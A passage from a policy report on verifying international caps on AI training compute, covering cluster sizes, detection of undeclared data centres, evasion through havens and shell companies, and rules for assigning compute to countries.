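where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run actually achieves, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, 29,000 of them perform about 10^24 operations a day, so they need 100 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

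The table gives the cluster needed for a 100-day run of each size. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the network but not cooling. Cooling could add 20 to 40 percent at peak. The costs are based on Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including buildings.

| Training run | H100s | Power | Cost | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
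| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | $15 million | About 340 American homes' electricity use |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | $150 million | One per cent of a 400 MW power station |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 41 MW | $1.5 billion | A large dedicated data centre |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 410 MW | $15 billion | Over two-fifths of Colossus 2 |

The lower the cap, the less the physical size of a cluster helps to enforce it. The cluster in the last row would be too large to hide from neighbours, utilities or satellites. The one in the first row would fit into a few shipping containers, and it is enough to reach the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. A developer who breaks a cap presumably wants to exceed it by a good margin, so the 10^25 row may be a fairer test of that ceiling. But a developer willing to take two years could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP with about 400 H100s.

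Newer chips make the cluster smaller still. When Colossus 2 added 110,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, Epoch AI raised its estimates of the site's capacity by 278,000 H100-equivalents and 251 megawatts, or about 2.5 H100-equivalents and 2.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 11,400 GB300s and 26 megawatts, instead of 29,000 H100s and 41 megawatts.

The cluster at the bottom of the table is only about the size of a piece of furniture. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard rack, a little over two metres tall, that holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts. Two of these racks could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 80 days. The table assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but most leading developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which can nearly double a chip's speed.

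### Finding sites that nobody has declared

Analysts usually knew roughly where to look for the sites described so far. Epoch AI starts from company announcements, news reports and existing databases, then confirms each site by its cooling equipment, backup generators and substation. In December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary sites too small or obscure to have attracted attention. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. It considers them better for tracking construction than for showing what happens afterwards.

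Searching for unknown sites seems to work down to about 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an image classifier that recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Smaller sites are harder to recognise mainly because their cooling equipment stands out less. A site with 10,000 H100s needs a large cooling plant that looks odd beside a small building. With 1,000, the chillers resemble those on a hospital or hotel, and with 100, the whole facility fits into a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, and better methods might lower it.

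There are exceptions above 10 megawatts too. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks get hotter. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that outsiders can't rule out deliberately concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 10^26 row.

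Heat is another clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that data centres may stay at nearly the same temperature day and night because the chips never stop, and infrared cameras can detect this. But satellites are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind.

Electricity records may reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether American grid data could expose a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft exempts from registration. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 households, so it is very unlikely to be mistaken for a home. Most businesses use far less power at night, so a small cluster with its own meter would stand out among them too.

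British Columbia's local utility has already done something similar to catch cannabis growers, who were stealing power at some 4,000 sites at the peak. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. If a cluster shares a meter with a much larger customer, grid data can only narrow the search, and inspectors have to visit the remaining candidates. In many of Parshall's scenarios this would take about as many visits as American workplace safety inspectors make, roughly 30,000 a year.

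These results are much more encouraging for finding clusters in member countries than in havens. Satellite imaging requires nobody's permission, but collecting power data requires the utility's cooperation and flying aircraft overhead requires access to the country's airspace, and a non-party can refuse both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining images and suppliers' records with inspections of suspect sites, but a non-party can refuse inspections too. Members could therefore expect to find a cluster of 29,000 H100s in a haven if it wasn't carefully hidden, but they would probably need an informant or a supplier's records to find a cluster of 290.

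Parshall leaves off-grid power for later work, so sites with their own power plants are a further gap. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), developers of the largest proposed AI campuses plan to build and run their own off-grid supply. But gas turbines that generate a gigawatt are easy to see from above, so the gap matters mostly for small sites.

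Counting the world's AI chips gives an upper limit on how many could be hidden. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. If these were all H100s in one place, they could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in a month. They are far more likely to belong to many small, harmless owners. Still, the unaccounted-for total is several times larger than any cluster in the table, so chip counts can't yet give members much reassurance.

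### A building does not reveal its user

A cluster can change users without looking any different from above. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* notes "no major changes" between February and an image taken on 15 June, apart from some solar panels. The cluster's owner and Anthropic are both American. If the new tenant had been foreign and compute were counted by the user's country, 276,000 H100-equivalents would have moved to another country's total, and satellite images would not have shown it.

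Even the owner of the chips is sometimes a guess. At the end of October, Epoch AI changed the owner it listed for a site in Inner Mongolia from VNET, a Chinese data centre company, to "ByteDance (speculative)". Satellite images are therefore good evidence for a host basis but weak evidence for the other three.

It is just as hard to see what a data centre is being used for. One that trains a forbidden model looks the same as one that answers customers' questions. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that a power meter at the site can distinguish the two fairly well, but inspectors need permission to install it.

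### Chips compared with money

| | Bank deposit | AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Size | An entry in a bank's records | From two racks to a site with more power capacity than San Diego's average demand |
| Mobility | Can go to any bank that will take it | Needs a building, power, cooling and technicians |
| Time to relocate | About a day | Half a year at the very fastest, more often two or three years |
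| Suppliers | Thousands of banks and company-formation firms | One dominant chip factory owner and three makers of the necessary memory |
| Traces | Files held by the bank and the firm that set up the company | Purchases, permits, construction, heat, power use, deliveries and staff |

The comparison favours the regulator on every row for large clusters, but it is much closer for small ones. The $160 million that the French heiress kept in Swiss accounts would pay for the cluster in the 10^25 row, and a rich individual could afford the one in the 10^24 row several times over. A cluster of that size still has to come from one of a few suppliers, so members that recorded every sale would have a trace of it even if the building looked like any other. Sales records therefore become more important as the cap gets lower.

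The times in the table are for building a new site. xAI took six or seven months from buying the warehouse to running the first chips, which was unusually fast. If a haven already has an empty building with power, a developer could fill it in far less time, and the images would show little construction. The members would have to notice the building before the chips arrive.

A customer who rents computing power can move almost as quickly as a depositor, because no chips have to be moved. In the deposit studies, roughly four-fifths of the money that left a haven after a treaty went to other havens. Leakage of rented work could conceivably be as high if the havens had spare clusters to rent. The size and weight of the hardware limit how many such clusters exist, but do not stop a new customer from using one.

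Finding a hidden cluster late helps members less than finding hidden money late helps a tax office, because the developer keeps the finished model. The best time to look is therefore during construction, which is also when satellites are most useful.

### Whether developers would move

No country caps AI compute, so the evidence on relocation is indirect. The closest statistical study, *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026), compared data centre openings before and after countries adopted privacy rules on sending personal data abroad that were at least as strict as the EU's.

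Stricter rules did not drive data centres out. Countries with above-median GDP gained about 1.2 more new data centres a year than they otherwise would have, an increase of around 40 percent. There was no measurable change in poorer countries. Across all countries, the estimated gain was about 0.8 a year, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Neighbouring countries did not gain or lose data centres, although the test could not detect a shift further away, such as from Europe to the United States.

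This is less reassuring for a compute cap than it looks. A data-transfer law gives companies a reason to build at home, because it makes processing their customers' data abroad difficult. A cap gives them a reason to build abroad, because it forbids some of the work at home and leaves their customers where they are. Kässi and Lehdonvirta also found that the laws had no effect on data centres for mining cryptocurrency, which uses no personal data and goes where power is cheap. A training run is more like mining in this respect, because it can happen almost anywhere with enough electricity. If countries in the agreement refused models trained outside it, training would be closer to the data-transfer case, because companies would have to train inside the agreement to sell there.

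Companies have fairly little commercial incentive to move data centres for low taxes or cheap power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life and calculated what various changes would cost.

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at double the price | $441 million |
| Loss of state tax incentives | $338 million |
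| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Chips and servers account for most of the cost of building a data centre and are priced similarly everywhere, so a haven can't offer a much cheaper cluster, but it can get one built sooner. That advantage would grow if members enforced their cap through slow approvals for every new data centre, including harmless ones. In the model, a one-year delay moves the United States from second place among ten countries to fifth. According to the paper, the model relies on many contestable assumptions, and its trends are more reliable than any single figure.

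The model also leaves out the main reason to flee a cap, which is the value of the forbidden AI model. A 100-megawatt data centre can earn its $10 billion by serving customers with permitted models, so its owner would have little reason to leave. But a developer who expects a larger model to beat every competitor might move despite a year's delay and double the power bill. The few projects the cap targets could therefore move while most of the industry stayed, and their move would not be visible in general investment figures.

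People who write about AI policy disagree over whether regulation drives the industry abroad. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that investment flows towards regulated markets, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and unclear liability paralyses companies. Much of the research behind this argument concerns environmental rules, which generally had small effects on competitiveness. For the opposing view, Abiri cites Vice President Vance, who warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2023 that the company might leave the EU if its rules were too strict. OpenAI still sells in the EU, where the AI Office supervises it.

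Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, support taxes on AI but warn that a tax on electricity or water could lead companies to "shop" for jurisdictions and move computation offshore. They do not estimate how many companies would do so. Colossus 2 may be a small example, if xAI put its turbines in Mississippi to get faster approval. The company moved only the part of the project that the permit covered, and only across a state line.

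Abiri is probably right about rules that a company can follow while carrying on with its business, such as reporting and safety tests. Europe had under 5 percent of AI computing in 2025, but this is not good evidence against Abiri's view, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute much of Europe's weakness to slow permits and grid connections. Faivre and Cen's warning better fits a developer who wants to exceed a cap, because that developer can comply only by giving up the run.

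### Data centres at sea and in orbit

A developer might try to leave every country's territory by putting AI chips in sealed capsules on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that this is an unlikely route compared with underground or disguised sites on land. Existing capsules are tiny. Microsoft's largest trial used 240 kilowatts and had no AI chips, and the company ended the project in 2024.

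A cluster of 100,000 H100s could be powered and cooled underwater, but repairing it would be impractical. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, the run had an unexpected interruption about every three hours, and technicians can't reach a faulty cable inside a sealed capsule. The site would also need a submarine power cable, which perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay, and outsiders can in principle track those ships. The capsules are hard to detect once they are running, so members would again have to watch for construction.

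A barge would be easier to maintain. The American start-up NetworkOcean has announced plans for one with 2,048 H100s, though it has so far struggled to get permits for a small test capsule in San Francisco Bay. By the formula above, those chips could perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. If the barge stayed on the high seas, the developer could choose its host country as easily as a shipowner chooses a flag. The barge would still need power, which is hard to supply far from shore.

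Computing in orbit is further off. The satellites described in China in Space's *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities* mostly use AI to sort their own pictures. An orbital cluster would also be difficult to hide because governments track launches. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it.

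## Which way of counting each evasion route defeats

Once members of a compute agreement have found a cluster abroad, they still have to agree whose total it counts towards. Developers can get round each of the four ways of counting fairly easily. The table covers each of the three evasion routes and assumes that a developer from a member country wants its chips to count towards no member's total.

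| Route | Host basis | Owner basis | Operator basis | User basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the cluster to a non-party | Fails, because the chips are outside | Works, because the parent company hasn't moved | Works if a member's company still runs the site | Works, because the customer hasn't moved |
| Shell companies | Works, because a building has an address | Fails if nobody can trace the parent | Usually works, because somebody has to run the machines | Fails if the customer is a shell too |
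| Split control | Fails if the host is the outsider | Fails if the owner is the outsider | Fails if the operator is the outsider | Fails if the customer is the outsider |

Split control can defeat any basis for counting compute, but only if the developer has given an outsider the role that the basis counts. A developer from a member country is itself the user, and it can't give up that role without hiding behind a shell company.

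The routes are more dangerous in combination. If the developer moves the cluster to a non-party, puts the chips in a shell company's name and hires an operator from another non-party, only the user basis still covers the compute. A second shell company posing as the customer may defeat that too. Customer checks are a weak last defence because, as Ansari points out, a customer that one provider rejects can split its work among several providers or countries.

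Moving abroad is the easiest evasion route to counter, and central banks dealt with a version of it decades ago. In the 1970s, large banks began booking loans through offices in the Caribbean, where statistics based on location revealed little about who was lending. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2024) describes how central banks told banks to report their foreign offices' business together with the head office's. In the resulting figures, positions in the Cayman Islands "disappear" and are counted under the parent banks' home countries instead. Loans between offices of the same bank cancel out, which avoids double counting.

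A later version of these banking statistics also traces a loan past the borrower to whoever guarantees it. Counting loans this way lowered banks' claims on major financial centres by some 6 to 15 percent in March 2024. A compute register could likewise record who guarantees each customer's rental payments. But the banking statistics impose no limit that a bank could escape by hiding its parent company. Banks also have supervisors in their home countries who can demand the figures, and most owners of AI chips do not.

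### What today's figures count

Most published figures for national compute count it by host country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States hosted around 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China around 15 percent. It also warned that a machine's location does not show who owns it or who can use it. The OECD method described in *The geography of AI compute* counts the places where nine large cloud companies offer AI chips.

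Epoch AI's separate count by owner assigns rented chips to the cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, so most of it appears under Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and others. This hardly affects the American total, since those companies are American too. It matters more for China, whose total leaves out the chips Chinese companies rent abroad, including any Alibaba rented from Megaspeed.

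There seems to be no comparable public count of compute by user. To cap each country's use, negotiators would have to start from what its government declared, and if the caps were a percentage of present use, every government would have a reason to overstate its use.

### One cluster and six possible accounts

Suppose country M has joined an agreement that caps its total at 100,000 H100-equivalents, and clusters inside M already use the full amount. A developer from M then uses another 30,000 in country N, which has not joined. A company registered in N owns these chips, and the developer secretly owns the company. The chips' operator comes from country P, which has joined with a cap of 80,000 and has 40,000 in use.

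| Basis | Who is charged for the 30,000 | M's account | P's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | No member | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Owner, if members trace the parent | M | 130,000 | 40,000 |
| Owner, if the trail stops at the local company | No member | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Operator | P | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| User, if the developer is the named customer | M | 130,000 | 40,000 |
| User, if the local company is the named customer | No member | 100,000 | 40,000 |

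M breaks its cap in only two of the six results, and both depend on somebody discovering the developer's role. The operator basis at least charges the chips to a member, P, but P has room for them under its cap. Both governments can then truthfully report that they have kept to their caps, although M's developer has 30,000 more chips than M's cap was meant to allow. A treaty meant to keep M from pulling ahead of its rivals would have failed, but one meant only to limit the world total would not, because the two countries together use 170,000 of the 180,000 chips they are allowed.

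### Charging every member with a link

A stricter rule would count the cluster toward the cap of every member that has any of the four roles. The cluster would count once toward M's cap, even though M's developer is both owner and user, and it would also count toward P's. If the shell company kept M's involvement hidden, the cluster would still count toward P's cap. It would go uncounted only if countries outside the agreement held all the visible roles.

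The drawback is double counting. If every link were known, M's account would show 130,000 chips and P's 70,000, a total of 200,000 for 170,000 actual chips. A chip would count four times if a different member filled each of the four roles, but only once if a company owned, ran and used it at home.

Governments would therefore press their companies to do everything at home. A host like Malaysia could lose foreign customers who were breaking no limit. Nobody would be able to work out from the national caps how many chips the agreement really allowed. Companies would also have to report the same cluster to as many as four governments. Multinationals complained that complying with the global minimum tax cost far more than the tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026).

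The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) gave each country two limits. A national ceiling covered its own tanks and other heavy weapons, and a territorial ceiling covered the ground weapons on its soil, including foreign ones. A German tank stationed in Poland would have counted towards Germany's national ceiling and Poland's territorial one, without inflating either total. A compute agreement could likewise give M one limit for the chips on its territory and another for the chips its companies own or use anywhere.

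Counting compute wherever it is located would be a change from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Both of that treaty's ceilings applied only between the Atlantic and the Urals, so a Russian tank further east counted towards neither. A similar geographic limit in a compute agreement would exempt every haven.

The treaty also let weapons in transit spend up to 21 days in a country without counting towards its territorial ceiling. A similar allowance for short-term rentals would be a serious mistake, because 30,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about ten days. The double ceilings were never really tested, because NATO members refused to ratify the treaty until Russia ended its military presence in Moldova and Georgia. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Russia never did.

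### Charging only the highest claim

The other way to limit double counting is to rank the claims and count the compute only under the first one that applies. If the order is borrowed from the minimum tax, the compute counts against the cap of the host's country if that country is a member. Otherwise it counts against the cap of the first member among the owner's, operator's and user's countries, in that order. The two rules compare as follows in the example.

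| Rule | What members know | M's account | P's account | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every linked member | All the roles | 130,000 | 70,000 | 200,000 |
| Every linked member | Only the operator | 100,000 | 70,000 | 170,000 |
| Highest claim only | All the roles | 130,000 | 40,000 | 170,000 |
| Highest claim only | Only the operator | 100,000 | 70,000 | 170,000 |

Under the highest-claim rule, the sum always matches the real number of chips. The rule also gives P a reason to investigate, because 30,000 chips move off P's account if it can prove that M's developer owns the local company. P's own operator is well placed to supply that proof.

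Under this order, though, if the local company were independent and only rented its chips to M's developer, the chips would count as P's even if everyone knew who the customer was. Ranking the user above the operator would assign them to M, whose developer decides what to train. The operator would then be the fallback when nobody can identify the owner or the customer. The second order seems better because the operator is hard to hide but often has the least say in what the chips do.

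A ranking also gives members a new way to cheat. A small member with a large unused allowance could charge foreign developers a fee to set up holding companies there. Its claim as the owner's country would override everyone else's, and it might never check what the chips were doing.

Tax negotiators foresaw this problem. Under the rules explained in the OECD's *FAQs on model GloBE rules* (2025), one country's tax cancels the others' claims only if its law has "qualified" status. Countries can get this status provisionally, before a full review of the law and continued monitoring of how they apply it. A compute agreement could similarly refuse to recognise a member's claim until inspectors had tested its register of chips.

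All of this concerns national totals. Every linked member should still have a duty to stop a forbidden run, as at the Gulf sites, because two orders to stop the same run do no more harm than one. If the highest-claim rule also applied to that duty, P could let the run continue by arguing that M was responsible.

Better hardware could eventually remove some of these difficulties. Ansari describes a tamper-proof processor that would sit beside each AI chip, track its operations and prevent double counting. The design still needs years of research, and even a perfect version would measure how much work a chip did without determining which country should be responsible for it.

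### Levers that do not depend on counting

Members can also act against a cluster without agreeing whose it is. They can refuse to supply chips, refuse to buy any model trained on it, or forbid their own people and companies to take part.

| Lever | Moving the cluster | Shell companies | Split control | Cases that support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Stops new chips but not old ones | Works if sellers refuse buyers they can't trace | Works whoever runs or rents the site | Montreal Protocol, US chip rules |
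| Market access | Works if the developer wants to sell | Works if the seller must prove how it trained the model | Works on the same condition | Tuna import bans, FATCA |
| Duties on members' people and firms | Works if the developer still has staff or assets in a member country | Fails while the link stays secret | Works if each member forbids its own part | Gulf data centres, in theory |

Controls on chip supply have the widest reach. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project outside the United States for which they had information on the chips. American companies operated only 56 percent of such projects by value. Countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa had over $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Orders to operators might not affect those projects, but a refusal to sell chips would. The data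 end in 2024, so the share of American chips may be lower now.

In the example, the seller's one good opportunity to stop the purchase is before delivery. An order for 30,000 H100s from an unknown company is about 40 times the threshold in the American remote-access rule, so a seller could hardly overlook it. After delivery, members can only withhold replacements.

Duties on members' own firms are more useful at that point. P can order its operator to keep records and stop a forbidden run even if nobody has connected the local company to M. M can punish the developer if the connection comes out. Some governments might go further and claim authority over conduct abroad. According to Richardson and colleagues, international law lets a state do this when the conduct has substantial effects on its territory. A member could argue that a dangerous training run in N has such effects. It would still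 need to reach the developer or its assets, so the claim would work best against developers who travel, bank or own property in member countries.

There is less evidence for this lever than for the other two. The Gulf sites show that American companies hold the necessary controls, but there is no public example of a government ordering an operator abroad to stop a training run.

Restricting market access has better evidence from other fields, and it still works after training has finished. But the tuna bans make it look more effective than it would be for AI, because the fishing boats had no use for hundreds of tons of bluefin except to sell it, mostly in Japan, while a developer can use a model privately.

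### Can members press a large outsider?

In these cases, pressure worked on smaller countries but not on large ones. Trade pressure changed the behaviour of Honduras, Panama and Belize and probably helped to bring South Korea into the ozone treaty. After the G20 threatened sanctions in 2009, tax havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year. But pressure has not brought the United States into the Common Reporting Standard, and Russia still exports most of its seaborne crude on sanctioned tankers. India and China joined the ozone treaty only after holding out for money.

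An outsider's size may matter less than what it needs from other countries. South Korea's industry was large but depended on foreign buyers. The United States controls the financial market that other countries would have to threaten to close. Its position is even stronger in AI, because a coalition without it would have little to withhold from it.

Proposals for compute agreements mostly avoid the problem by assuming that the United States and China have joined. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) argues that a treaty must include both countries to be effective. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed, and that any country left outside is much less capable. According to supercomputer figures for March 2025, countries other than the United States and China hosted only about a tenth of the world's supercomputer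 performance, so members could plausibly pressure them. If the United States stayed out, three-quarters of that performance would be outside the agreement.

American policy also makes the choice of basis harder. The United States applies ownership and user tests to Chinese companies in any country, but it demanded an exemption when other governments wanted to tax American multinationals' foreign profits. It might join a compute agreement and still insist on a host basis for its own companies. An American developer could then escape the cap openly in N, while a developer from M would have to use shell companies to do the same.

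### New members or a rival bloc

Pressure can also drive outsiders together instead of bringing them into the agreement. The ozone treaty's trade bans left non-members with a shrinking market, and nearly all of them joined. But many of the tankers that lost their flags moved to the Russian register, and some now sail with a naval escort. Barrett's theory allows for both results. When membership is below the tipping point, countries outside do better by trading with one another, so a coalition that imposes its bans with too few members may create a rival bloc.

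These two cases differ in whether an outsider could replace what the members withheld. No country could offer South Korea another market as large as America and Europe, but Russia could offer a tanker a flag and protection. For compute, that outsider could be China, which could sell its own chips to havens if it stayed out of the agreement.

A rival chip supplier could help a haven undermine a strict cap more easily than a loose one. Weaker chips and a shortage of them would be a real handicap for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but would hardly matter for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which needs the equivalent of only 290 H100s for 100 days.

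There are already signs of separate American and Chinese spheres. Richardson and colleagues found operators from both countries in only five places: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Far more countries had only one of the two. The real overlap is probably larger, because their public sources undercount Chinese projects. Even so, many governments would already have a supplier to side with.

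If pressure fails, the agreement may not last. Finke thinks that a non-party with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could give them grounds to leave under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. But the article applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating a compute cap will have foreseen havens, so members would probably have to rely on a withdrawal clause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that leaders who feared a secret project elsewhere might consider cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

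Finke recommends a notice period of four months for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. Members could then leave before an outsider that had just acquired the chips could catch up. The MIRI draft requires twelve months. Under the draft's low ceiling, even four months might be too long, since a haven could install 290 chips in an existing building within weeks. But a short notice period also weakens the members' threats, because a haven's government has less reason to give in to a coalition that could break up in four months.
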